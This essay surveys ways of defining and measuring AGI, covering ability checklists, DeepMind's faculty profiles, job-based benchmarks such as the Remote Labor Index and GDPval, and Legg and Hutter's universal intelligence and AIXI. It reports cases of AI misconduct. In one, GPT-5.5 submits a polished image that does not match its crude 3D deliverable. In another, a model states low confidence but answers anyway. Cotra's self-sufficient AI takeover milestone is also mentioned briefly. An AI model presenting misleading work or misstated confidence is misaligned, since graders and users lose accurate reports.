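Hendrycks and colleagues give every heading ten points to express "agnosticism" about which abilities matter most, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. On-the-spot reasoning gets no extra weight, although it predicts people's performance on many other tests, because that correlation may not hold for AI systems.

But equal weights are neutral only if the headings are the right size. Three of the ten concern memory. GPT-5 would have scored 61% if the paper had merged memory storage and retrieval into one heading, and 60% if it had left out speed. The weights within the headings are unequal, and some are hard to defend. Planning and moving a mouse pointer quickly are worth one point each, while transcribing speech is worth four.

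These choices affect what the intermediate scores mean. Of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4, ten came from the categories for seeing and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero, and seven came from reasoning. Someone who cares about scientific research would probably weigh those two gains very differently. Reading GPT-5's total as "57% of the way to AGI" would also be a mistake, because nobody knows whether the remaining points are as hard to earn as the first ones.

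### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues, writing in March 2026, also list ten headings, but they give no total score, so they do not have to weigh the headings against each other. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions (planning, holding back impulses and switching approach). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of these. Knowledge of subjects such as history or law comes under memory. They leave out processing speed because it depends partly on hardware and networks, but they would measure it separately.

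The protocol has three stages. Testers first run the system on a wide range of tasks, including some that isolate a single faculty and some that are easy for people but hard for machines. They keep the tasks private and have a third party audit the tasks and the results. They then collect the human baseline, and finally plot the system's percentile for each faculty.

The result is a profile of how the system compares with people in each faculty. A system below the human median in any faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real work. A system above the median in all ten matches at least half the sample on each, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten matches almost anyone. Burnell and colleagues hold that a system that lags behind people in any faculty lacks human generality, but they do not say which profile would make a system AGI.

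A tester who drops the total score still has to combine scores within each ability, for example by merging the scores from many memory tasks into one. Burnell and colleagues suggest either pooling the task scores or using an item-response model, which estimates ability from the difficulty of the questions a test-taker gets right. They also want testers to report uncertainty, since a model can give quite different results when it repeats a task.

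The paper shows profiles only for invented systems because good tests were missing for half the abilities on its list: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. To fill the gap, Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a site for data-science contests, ran a public competition with $200,000 in prizes. Burnell and colleagues announced it on 17 March 2026, and entries closed on 16 April.

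One of the four grand prizes, worth $25,000 each, went to GAUGE, a test of whether a model acts on its uncertainty. According to *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026), a press release from the winners' employer, Eros Innovation, the designers tested eight models on mathematics, logic and factual questions. They measured how accurately each model judged its own confidence, whether it changed its behavior when uncertain, and whether the two were connected. A test of stated confidence alone would miss a model that rates an answer as doubtful and gives it anyway.

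A bet can expose this kind of gap. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, zxsimon proposes letting a model choose between answering and abstaining, with money at stake. Suppose a right answer earns one dollar, a wrong one costs four, and abstaining costs nothing. To maximize its average winnings, the model should answer only if its chance of being right is above 80%. A model that reports 60% confidence and answers anyway is either misreporting its confidence or failing to use it.

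Turn Bench, a set of simple games whose conditions change halfway through, won zxsimon and a partner a prize for executive functions. In the farm games, a player either gathers resources each turn or spends several turns building a farm that will produce them. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Haiku spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time, wrote that this had been "a critical mistake", and kept building. In the battle games, a player must work out which creatures beat which. The Chinese model Qwen3-30B found an ideal match-up on its third turn, then spent about ten turns checking worse ones, until the game reversed the rules and made what it had learned useless.

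All five people who tried the games found them trivial, but five people are far from the representative sample that Burnell and colleagues want. Turn Bench also stops some games early to save money, and in the farm games it awards a win as soon as a model switches to the right plan. zxsimon acknowledges that Turn Bench provides no evidence linking its scores to models' success at work. Psychologists have decades of evidence linking people's scores on tests of mental ability to their success at work, but little of this kind exists for language models.

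### Whether human abilities divide up machines

Factor analysis finds the abilities on which people differ. An ability that all adults have to about the same degree never appears as a factor, however essential it is, and a machine might lack such an ability. Factor analysis of machines would have the same limitation. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score zero for memory storage, so an analyst who had only their scores would see no variation in it and would leave it out, though Hendrycks and colleagues call it perhaps the most significant bottleneck.

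Scores on different abilities may also correlate for different reasons in machines than in people. Ilić and Gignac (2024) and Ren and colleagues (2024), whom Hendrycks and colleagues cite, found that many abilities of AI systems are highly correlated with the compute used in pretraining. This resembles a general factor, but it may reflect little more than the size of the training run. A person who is excellent at mathematics can almost certainly remember a conversation from the day before, whereas GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and none for this kind of memory.

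Hendrycks and colleagues concede part of this when they decline to treat reasoning scores as a measure of an AI system's overall intelligence. This is reasonable, but it weakens their case for this particular theory. If the correlations found in people do not carry over to machines, the ten headings are a checklist of things people can do. Its breadth may make it a good checklist, but a century of factor analysis is no longer evidence that it divides machine abilities correctly.

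Burnell and colleagues are more modest about their list, which they call a starting point. They expect that some aspects of human cognition may not matter for machines, and note that machines already have abilities people lack, such as perceiving distance with lasers. Text is an awkward case because people read it with their eyes or fingertips, while a language model receives it directly. They propose that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it on a page.

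A list of mental abilities borrowed from human psychology can still be useful for testing capability, because a failure is informative whatever its cause. For example, a system that retains nothing overnight cannot do work that depends on yesterday's instructions. A pass is less informative, because psychologists know from experience what else a person who does well on pattern puzzles can probably do, but no comparable evidence exists for a machine with the same score.

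### Search and notes in place of memory

Hendrycks and colleagues switch off search when they test whether a model invents facts, and external tools when they test memory storage, because a model can use a strength to cover a weakness. They call this a "capability contortion". Web search, for example, makes up for a model's unreliable recall of its training and also hides its lack of a private memory that it can update. Developers similarly paste whole documents or conversations into a model's context window, the text it can take in at once, because it can't store them. The paper argues that this uses a lot of computation, overloads the model's attention and does not work for tasks that build up information over weeks.

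Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any tools built into it, because developers often do not disclose how their products work, the parts may not be separable, and a test of the bare model would be a poor guide to the product people use. They accept that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, the software around the model. This is awkward because we would not normally say that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

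A chat product that saves notes about each conversation and reads them back in the next one could answer many of the questions about phone numbers and stories after 48 hours. The DeepMind protocol counts the notes as part of the system, but a tester following the Hendrycks rules might treat them as an external tool and give no points. If GPT-5 received three points out of ten for using such notes, its plain average would rise only from 57 to 60, but its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 54.

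People who want to know what a system can do have good reason to let it use notes, since we would not call someone forgetful for keeping a diary. Banning notes can help diagnose which part of a system is weak. The ban is harder to justify in a definition of AGI, because it makes the definition depend on how a system does a task as well as whether it can. If notes and long contexts do fail over several weeks, a test of that length will show it without a ban.

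Allowing tools does not mean giving credit for tools that nobody has built yet. Some people say today's models already have enough raw intelligence to be AGI and lack only the right software around them. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, replies that some of the gaps look like gaps in skill. Even if they were not, he argues, building that software is a large part of the challenge, and we do not have AGI until someone has built it.

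### Published tests and leaked answers

Many of the tests behind the Hendrycks pass marks are public, including exam papers and well-known benchmarks. If the questions were in a model's training data, a high score may show only that it remembers the answers. Lothian (2026), who entered the DeepMind competition, starts from this problem in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026*, arguing that general benchmarks mix up recall and reasoning, so a good result on an apparently new problem is hard to interpret.

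Hendrycks and colleagues treat most pass marks as provisional, subject to checks for memorization such as rewording the questions or replacing them with similar ones. They also keep two sets of Raven's matrices private. Since their definition refers to tasks and not to particular datasets, a tester can replace a leaked test with a new one. The DeepMind protocol goes further by recommending private tasks and outside auditors throughout.

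Private questions prevent a model from memorizing answers, but a developer can still train it on thousands of puzzles of the same kind. The model might then use its practice with the format to do well on puzzles it has never seen. This matters most for tests of on-the-spot reasoning, which are supposed to measure how well a system copes with novelty. Varying the format, as Burnell and colleagues recommend, makes such practice less useful but also makes it harder to compare results from one year to the next.

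### Levels of ability and speed of learning

A list of abilities mostly measures skill, which Chollet distinguishes from the ability to learn, but some tasks on the Hendrycks list do require learning. The memory tasks include teaching a system a procedure and checking a week later whether it can still follow it. The card-sorting test comes closest to measuring speed of learning, because the test-taker has to work out a rule from being told "right" or "wrong", then work out a new one when the rule changes without warning. A system passes if it makes fewer than 15 errors, so a slow learner fails. But this test is worth one point out of 100, and GPT-5 did not earn it.

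Burnell and colleagues treat learning as a faculty of its own, with entries for concept formation, language learning, and learning from rewards, observation and practice. They also say that truly adaptive systems should retain what they learn after training ends. This answers much of the objection in principle. But their protocol, which compares people and systems on the same tasks under the same conditions, doesn't limit what a system may have learned beforehand, so a pretrained model starts with a large advantage.

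Hidden, unfamiliar games reduce this advantage, and ARC Prize (2026) described its own games as easy for people but still hard for AI in mid-2026. Most of the Hendrycks list does not have this protection. Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics account for 29 of GPT-5's 57 points, and a system earns the same points whether it learned these subjects from a school library or from a large part of the internet.

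## Using paid work as the list of domains

Hendrycks and colleagues had to decide how many of their ten headings should concern memory. Using paid work as the list of domains means that researchers don't have to draw one up themselves. Employers already divide human activity into jobs, pay more for some than for others, and usually notice when somebody does one badly.

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed the "employment test". To pass, AI programs must be "able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans". Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* reports that he suggested measuring progress by the fraction of jobs that machines could do acceptably, and that he took sample jobs from America's Job Bank, a listing of vacancies. The examples on his lecture slides include receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer, as well as housekeeping cleaner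 and roofer's helper.

Nilsson then relaxed the test to require only that machines be able to do the work, whether or not employers actually replace anyone. He did this partly because jobs also vanish for reasons unrelated to AI, as buggy-whip making did. A post by MIRI adopted the test as a working definition of AGI and suggested making it precise with a fixed list of important jobs and a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving tests for an American commercial driver's license.

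Exams are a risky substitute for the job itself. In a chapter for the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, Ernest Davis warns that tests designed to compare people, or to check whether a person is fit for something, can mislead when a machine takes them. A driving examiner does not check whether the candidate recognizes a child in a dragon costume as a child, because every human candidate would. The two best-known attempts to use paid work as the list of domains test systems on pieces of actual work.

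### The words of OpenAI's definition

OpenAI's charter also makes paid work the standard, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Anyone who wants to test a system against this definition has to decide how to interpret almost every word.

"Highly autonomous" rules out a system that works well only while a person corrects every step, but the charter does not say how autonomous a system must be. A contractor who asks the client two questions during a week's work is autonomous by ordinary standards, and a machine that did the same would presumably be autonomous too. A tester would have to decide whether twenty questions are too many.

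"Outperform" is a stricter requirement than Nilsson's "acceptably", and read literally it excludes a tie. The charter also leaves open whether it means quality, speed or cost. A system that writes slightly worse contracts than a lawyer at a hundredth of the price would not outperform the lawyer on quality, but it may still take most of the lawyer's clients.

The term "economically valuable" seems to exclude unpaid work, so it would count a nanny's childcare but not the same care given by a parent. It includes physical work.

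"Most" needs a unit. Imagine a town with five occupations:

| Occupation | Hours a week | Hourly wage | Weekly wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translators | 100 | $30 | $3,000 |
| Bookkeepers | 200 | $25 | $5,000 |
| Paralegals | 200 | $35 | $7,000 |
| Software developers | 400 | $100 | $40,000 |
| Cleaners | 1,100 | $15 | $16,500 |
| **Total** | **2,000** | | **$71,500** |

Three companies each sell a system that outperforms people in some of these occupations and is useless in the rest.

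| System | Share of occupations | Share of hours | Share of wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office system (translation, bookkeeping, paralegal work) | 60% | 25% | 21% |
| Coding system | 20% | 20% | 56% |
| Cleaning robot | 20% | 55% | 23% |

Each system does "most" of the town's work by one count but not by the other two. A lawyer drafting a contract with an AGI clause would have to choose among the three counts.

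Without an agreed count, disputes over whether a system meets the definition can't be settled. The policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 met OpenAI's definition. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting, disagreed in January 2026, saying, for example, that the model could not run a vending machine at a profit. One such failure is good evidence that a model doesn't meet a definition requiring virtually all cognitive tasks, which Cotra was also discussing. It is weak evidence when the definition requires only "most", since a system can fail at many tasks and still qualify.

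OpenAI has also defined AGI more loosely, in *Our vision for the future of AGI*, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". This wording avoids the problem of counting work because it doesn't specify anything for a tester to count.

### The Remote Labor Index

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents, meaning models that carry out many steps with software tools, on freelance projects that a professional has already completed. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. They removed physical work, teamwork, work that involves talking to clients, work whose results take time to judge (such as improving a site's search ranking), and anything that judges could not inspect in a web browser. They also dropped content writing, because AI could already do many of those projects. Excluding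 content writing makes scores lower than they would be on a random sample of freelance work.

They then advertised in the 43 remaining categories and bought past work from freelancers, paying an average of $41 per project. After reviewing the projects and adding some from outside Upwork, they had 240 in areas such as architecture, animation, product design and audio. Each consists of a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

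An agent receives the brief and the files and must deliver finished work without asking questions. Three people compare the result with the professional's work from the viewpoint of a reasonable client. The automation rate is the share of projects on which a majority judges that the agent's work is acceptable and satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does.

In October 2025 the best of six agents, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. Many failures were crude, such as submitting an eight-second video when the brief asked for eight minutes. Most successes were in audio editing, image generation, report writing and simple data visualization.

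The judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is expected when nearly every project fails. Two judges who each passed 2% of projects at random would agree on 96% of them. The researchers also re-examined every pass and found no wrongly rejected work in a sample of 50 projects, which is better evidence that the grading was reliable.

Mazeika and colleagues also added up what the completed projects had originally cost, and the ranking changed. Grok 4 completed more projects than GPT-5 (2.1% against 1.7%), but GPT-5's projects were worth more ($1,180 against $858). Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, which made up 1.2% of the total value.

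Scores have risen fast since then. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in mid-2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for that model, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best system still fails on most of the projects.

Part of the rise may come from the harness. The computer-use agents in the first round had a default limit of one hour. Fable 5 had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, a budget of $150 and a second agent that criticized its drafts. But Brand and Burnham, writing for the research group Epoch AI, note in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026) that a much longer time limit and more software were already in place when Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4%. Better models probably account for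 most of the increase after that.

Grading gets harder as the work improves. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it until its pass rate on earlier models matched that of human graders. The AI judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human graders passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom and submitted it with a crude 3D model that the picture was supposed to show. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice that the two don't match.

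### GDPval

OpenAI's own test, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, it includes the occupations with the largest total wages among those done mostly on a computer, meaning that a language model classified at least 60% of the occupation's tasks as digital. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations earn a total of $3 trillion a year. Practitioners with an average of 14 years' experience wrote at least 30 tasks for each occupation, modeled on their own work, for a total of 1,320. A typical task takes a professional about a day.

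For 220 of these tasks, other professionals from the same occupation ranked unlabeled work by a human expert and by AI models. The comparison was not perfectly blind because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

In the original paper, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with work at least as good as the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026) reports rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The test must be close to saturation, the point at which scores are too high to separate systems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for the company's September 2026 model, lists other tests of professional work but no GDPval score.

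All these figures count ties as successes. GPT-5.2's score of 71% at its highest effort setting included 50 points from wins and 21 from ties. If "outperform" excludes ties, the model outperformed the experts on only half the tasks, not "most" of them.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are both lists of economically valuable work, but GPT-5's results on them were very different. It had a win rate of about 39% on GDPval and completed 1.7% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. GDPval tasks mostly call for research and writing, while the Index's freelance projects mostly call for images, video, sound or 3D models, which GPT-5 and its contemporaries handled much less well.

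Beating an expert in a comparison also saves less time than one might expect. GPT-5 finished GDPval tasks about 90 times faster than the experts, who needed 404 minutes on average. But a professional who uses it has to review the result, which takes about 109 minutes, and has to do the task over if the result is not good enough, which happens 61% of the time. Since the model itself takes about 4.5 minutes, the expected total is

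4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes,

or 1.12 times as fast as working alone. The same calculation for GPT-4o, with a win rate of 12.5%, shows that using the model is slower than ignoring it. With a success rate of 85% and the other numbers unchanged, the total falls to about 174 minutes, which is 2.3 times as fast. The estimate leaves out the cost of disastrous mistakes. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing answers, they rated about 3% of them catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses.

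### Physical work and whole jobs

Nilsson's housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper appear on neither list, because Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical work and Patwardhan and colleagues chose mostly digital occupations. Perfect scores on both tests would therefore not show that a system outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Morris and colleagues argue that AGI should concern only non-physical tasks. That is a reasonable choice, but it effectively changes OpenAI's definition to "most work done on a computer", a considerably easier standard.

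Completing a project is only part of a job, even when the work is done on a computer. In both tests, the agent receives everything it needs at the start and submits its work once, with no client to consult and no colleagues. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut their prompts to 42% of the original length, leaving out details such as where in the files to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. Epoch AI has since tested models on its own staff's work. Brand and Burnham expect that even perfect scores would change jobs more than eliminate them, with people spending more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do.

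Another option is to test fewer jobs more completely. The roboticist Rodney Brooks chose two applications for an AGI agent and asked that it do them as well as one could expect a person to. Such a test covers much more of each job, but a developer could build a system for those two jobs alone.

### Prices and new jobs

Automation changes the prices used to value work. Suppose the coding system in the imaginary town lowers the price of an hour's programming from $100 to $10. Software development then accounts for $4,000 of the town's $35,500, or 11% instead of 56%. The system can do exactly what it did before, but programming is no longer most of the town's paid work by value.

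The obvious fix is to hold prices at a chosen date. The Remote Labor Index does this by using what each project originally cost. Mazeika and colleagues also measure "autoflation", the percentage by which the total cost of the fixed set of projects falls when a buyer uses the cheapest successful method for each. If three projects cost $100, $200 and $700, and an agent can complete only the first, for $5, the total falls from $1,000 to $905 and autoflation is 9.5%. An agent that can do only cheap projects scores low on this measure, even if it completes many of them.

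A fixed list goes out of date, though, because people whose work is automated move to work that isn't on it. In his newsletter *Import AI 464*, Jack Clark (2026) compares the growth of AI capability with the growth of human comparative advantage, meaning the work that people remain relatively better at. Mazeika and colleagues give the example of human calculators, clerks who did arithmetic for a living. When machines took over the arithmetic, the clerks learned other jobs that the machines could not do. Mazeika and colleagues argue that AI is different, because a system able to automate all current remote work "without overfitting" would probably have the general skills to take on new jobs too.

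### A collection of narrow systems

Much of that argument depends on the condition about overfitting, which here means learning the listed jobs without acquiring skills that carry over to others. OpenAI's definition refers to "systems" in the plural. A company could use recordings of enormous amounts of work to build 500 separate programs, one for each major occupation, and together they might outperform people at most of that work. This is a well-funded version of MIRI's Kludge AI. It would pass a test on any fixed list of jobs, but none of the programs could take up an occupation that appeared the following year.

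A tester could check whether a system can learn new work by scoring it on occupations that arose after its developers had finished building it. This would add a test of learning to a criterion based on performance, and people who doubt that AGI needs to learn well would object. Whether a system that learns poorly could still automate most work is a separate dispute.

Many people who use a jobs criterion would not mind if the kludge passed, because they care about the consequences. If 500 narrow programs took over most paid work, the effects on wages and tax revenue could be as large as if one general system had done it. Foresight Institute's *AI how close are we* makes a similar case for Nilsson's test, which also addresses when AI will have a major economic impact. The blog post *Beyond the Turing Test* likewise replaces the question of whether AI can think with "can it hold down a job?"

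This is a good defense of the criterion as a forecasting target, but not as a measure of generality. It also needs a further step, from what machines can do to what employers use them for. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy. They present this as a reason to test capabilities directly, since statistics on adoption and growth arrive late. The same delay is equally a reason not to treat a high GDPval score as a prediction of when mass unemployment will arrive. Nilsson's relaxed test also leaves out this step, because it measures only whether machines could do the jobs.

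Forecasters also want to know about more than economic effects. Cotra recommends choosing a milestone by the consequences that make it worth forecasting. She is concerned with whether AI could take over the world, so she proposes a "self-sufficient AI population", meaning AI systems, with their chips, robots and power supply, that could keep making copies of themselves if every human died. She thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Her milestone requires physical work, and wages are a poor guide to which work matters. Mining high-purity quartz for silicon chips employs very few people, but her AI population might not be able to reproduce without it.

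## Averaging performance over every possible environment

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence over every task that a computer could simulate, rather than a fixed list of jobs or abilities. It gives a system an absolute score instead of a percentile relative to humans. The paper starts from an informal definition that sums up many earlier ones, "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and replaces each of its terms with mathematics.

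### Agents, environments and rewards

An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is whatever responds to them. At each step, the environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent then chooses an action. Formally, the agent is a rule that turns the whole history so far into probabilities for its next action, and the environment is a rule that turns the history into probabilities for the next observation and reward. What goes on inside the agent makes no difference, so this is a very pure capability criterion.

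Legg and Hutter's example is a game in which someone tosses two coins and the player guesses whether there will be zero, one or two heads. A correct guess earns a dollar. With fair coins, guessing "one" is right half the time, and each of the other guesses is right a quarter of the time. If the coins are biased, a good player will notice after some rounds and change its guess.

Legg and Hutter did not want to assume that an agent understands language, so they convey the goal through rewards instead of instructions, as a trainer does with a dog. The agent has to find out for itself which behavior earns the reward.

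The measure includes only environments that are computable, meaning that a program could simulate them, and that never give a total reward above 1. Without the cap on reward, the ranking of two agents can depend on how long they run. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 every round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 every round. After 100 rounds the quick agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the explorer leads by 936 to 900. A fixed discount on later rewards would settle which is better, but somebody would have to choose the discount rate. With the cap, each environment spreads its limited reward over time in its own way, so the measure doesn't need a discount rate.

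### Weighting environments by complexity

There are infinitely many computable environments, so an average over them cannot weight them all equally. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones, measuring simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it in a loop, while a long random string has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can print it. The length depends on the programming language or, more exactly, on the idealized computer that runs the program, called the reference machine.

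Legg and Hutter favor simplicity because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers but continues with 58. We regard 10 as the intelligent answer because the rule behind it is simpler, so they want a measure that on average rewards agents for reasoning this way.

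The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ.

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent π can expect in environment μ, and represents its ability to achieve goals. K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, and the factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each additional bit of complexity. The sum over all environments represents the "wide range" in the informal definition.

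In a simplified example, only three environments exist. Two are games with a left and a right button. One rewards every press of the left button, and the other rewards the first press and every later press that differs from the one before it. The third environment rewards winning at chess. One agent is a simple learner that is good at spotting patterns in button games but very bad at chess. The other plays perfect chess but presses buttons at random. The complexities in this example are invented.

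| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Learner's reward | Chess program's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press left | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Switch buttons | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Chess | 12 bits | 1/4,096 | 0 | 1 |
| **Plain average** | | | **0.57** | **0.67** |
| **Weighted sum** | | | **0.138** | **0.078** |

The chess program has the higher plain average, but the learner's weighted score is almost twice as high. Perfect chess adds only 0.0002 to the weighted score, which the learner could match by raising its reward in the first game from 0.9 to 0.902. The real rules of chess would take far more than 12 bits to write down, so chess would have an even smaller weight.

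Legg and Hutter likewise rank the chess machine Deep Blue below an agent that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations, because that agent can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment. They did not know how a human would score. People should do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain is specialized for the human senses, and Legg and Hutter wondered whether people might score no better than some learning algorithms. The measure also has no passing score, so anyone using it as a criterion for AGI would have to choose one without a human score as a guide.

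### AIXI

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined before he and Legg published the measure. At each step it considers every environment that fits the history so far, giving more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward.

Suppose AIXI is in one of the three toy environments, has pressed the left button once and received a payment. This rules out chess but fits both button games. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, a ratio of four to one, so AIXI assigns 80% probability to "press left" and 20% to "switch buttons". It presses left again. If no payment comes, it rules out "press left" and switches buttons from then on.

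No computer can run the real AIXI, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. To be sure a program is the shortest that does a job, one would have to check every shorter program. Some of these run forever, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can identify which. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) points out that the universal intelligence score is incomputable for the same reason. Even if the complexities were known, AIXI would have to consider more possible futures than any real machine could handle.

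Researchers have built rough approximations, however. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) reports that one learned to play tic-tac-toe, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

### Versions that run

A practical test has to replace the infinite sum with a sample and the incomputable complexity measure with a computable one. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) proposed an "anytime" test, which a tester can stop at any moment and still get a score, though a longer test gives a better estimate. They intended the test for people, animals and machines of any speed and ability. Because a short test allows few environments, they required each one to distinguish good agents from bad ones, react immediately, and have balanced rewards. They also gave complex environments more weight than Legg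 and Hutter did.

The test begins with very simple environments and adjusts their complexity and speed to how well the agent is doing. The result reflects how far the agent gets, as Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013) explain in *On the universality of cognitive tests*.

A team that included Dowe and Hernández-Orallo then gave a prototype test to people and to standard learning algorithms, using the same exercises but different interfaces. People did not clearly beat the algorithms. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo concluded that the prototype "does not measure intelligence properly", possibly because it did not adapt to the agent, its patterns were too simple, and it included no social behavior. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, suspected that the environments' simple random patterns suited algorithms better than people. The result is awkward for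 a measure that is not based on human performance, because in practice its designers judged the test by their prior belief that people are more intelligent. If the test had ranked algorithms above people for good reasons, they would have had no obvious way to tell.

Legg and Veness stayed closer to the original formula. Their "algorithmic intelligence quotient" test generates random programs in BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, and uses each as an environment. The more symbols a program has, the less likely it is to be generated, so the sampling already weights the environments and the tester only has to average the agent's rewards. The test discards programs that run for too long, and it runs each program twice, once with the rewards reversed, so an agent that acts at random scores zero.

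"An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure" (Legg and Veness, 2011) compares a random agent, an agent that repeats the action with the highest average reward so far, three versions of Q-learning (a standard learning algorithm), and MC-AIXI (an approximation of AIXI). After 100,000 rounds per environment, the agents ranked in the expected order, with MC-AIXI first. In shorter runs MC-AIXI lost its lead because it learned slowly, while the order of the others stayed the same. The ranking therefore depends on how much experience the tester allows, whereas in the original formula the environments determine this.

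The experiment also suggests which environments the weighting favors. Almost 40% of the random programs had ten symbols or fewer, and Legg and Veness found those with fewer than five uninteresting. Programs of 20 symbols or more still made up a significant share because there are so many of them. By around 30 symbols, many environments seemed incomprehensible to Legg and Veness. The measure may therefore give little weight to anything people would recognize as a task, whether the programs are short or long.

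### Dependence on the reference machine

Every complexity in the formula depends on the reference machine. Suppose a different machine has chess built in, so that the chess environment takes 2 bits, while every other environment needs three more bits than before. The weights in the toy example become 1/64, 1/256 and 1/4. The learner now scores 0.017 and the chess program 0.26, so the ranking reverses although neither agent has changed.

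Mathematicians usually worry little about this choice, because any such machine can simulate any other using a translation program of fixed length. Changing machines therefore alters complexity by at most a constant. This is good enough for predicting a sequence, because a bad choice adds only a limited number of errors. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the constant could still change the ranking of agents, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple.

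Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that no such guarantee exists for AIXI. They take any computable policy, such as doing nothing, and construct an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. They then choose a reference machine that makes this environment simple enough to get about half of the total weight or more. AIXI, built on this machine, follows the policy unless the expected reward for doing so is already close to zero, because deviating is too risky. It therefore never learns whether deviating would really end its rewards. An agent that only predicts does not have this problem, because its mistakes do not cut it off from further evidence.

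An AIXI built with one universal Turing machine can score close to the minimum on a measure that uses another. The tester can also keep AIXI fixed and choose the measure's machine so that AIXI scores badly. Leike and Hutter construct a machine on which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to maximum reward, so AIXI scores almost 0 while agents that start differently score almost 1. On a suitable machine, even a policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter call the Legg-Hutter score "entirely subjective".

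Leike and Hutter agree that these machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural" by which to exclude them. Requiring a short translation program between the chosen machine and a standard one leaves open which machine should be the standard. The requirement may also exclude few bad machines. If the threat is to hold whenever the policy's expected reward is above one in a thousand, Leike and Hutter's bad machine needs only ten extra bits to run the good machine's programs.

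*Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) proposes using the physical universe as the reference machine, so that the complexity of a message becomes the volume of the smallest machine that can compute it. This removes the arbitrary choice in principle, but it is hard to see how a tester could use it. Legg and Veness offer the best practical defense, because their rankings held when they changed the number of symbols, the order of the outputs and the computation limit. But these were all variations on one language, and Legg and Veness describe their evidence as a single data point.

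The proofs concern the worst reference machines, so they don't show that two ordinary programming languages would give real agents very different scores. But they do undermine the claim that the measure is independent of human choices about which tasks matter. Legg and Veness note that a reference machine resembling Lisp would favor environments built from lists, and one resembling Prolog would favor those built from logical rules. They suggest that a machine modeled on the real world would weight challenges by how often they occur there. That would probably make the score more useful, but choosing such a machine is close to writing a list of domains to test.

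### Free computation and ready-made rewards

Universal intelligence doesn't take into account how much computation an agent uses. Legg and Hutter defend this by imagining a rat that can learn and solve problems as well as a person. They argue that we would not call the rat more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller. They accept that efficiency matters to engineers, but don't consider it part of the definition of intelligence. They would even count a gigantic table of precomputed answers as intelligent if it did well across enough environments.

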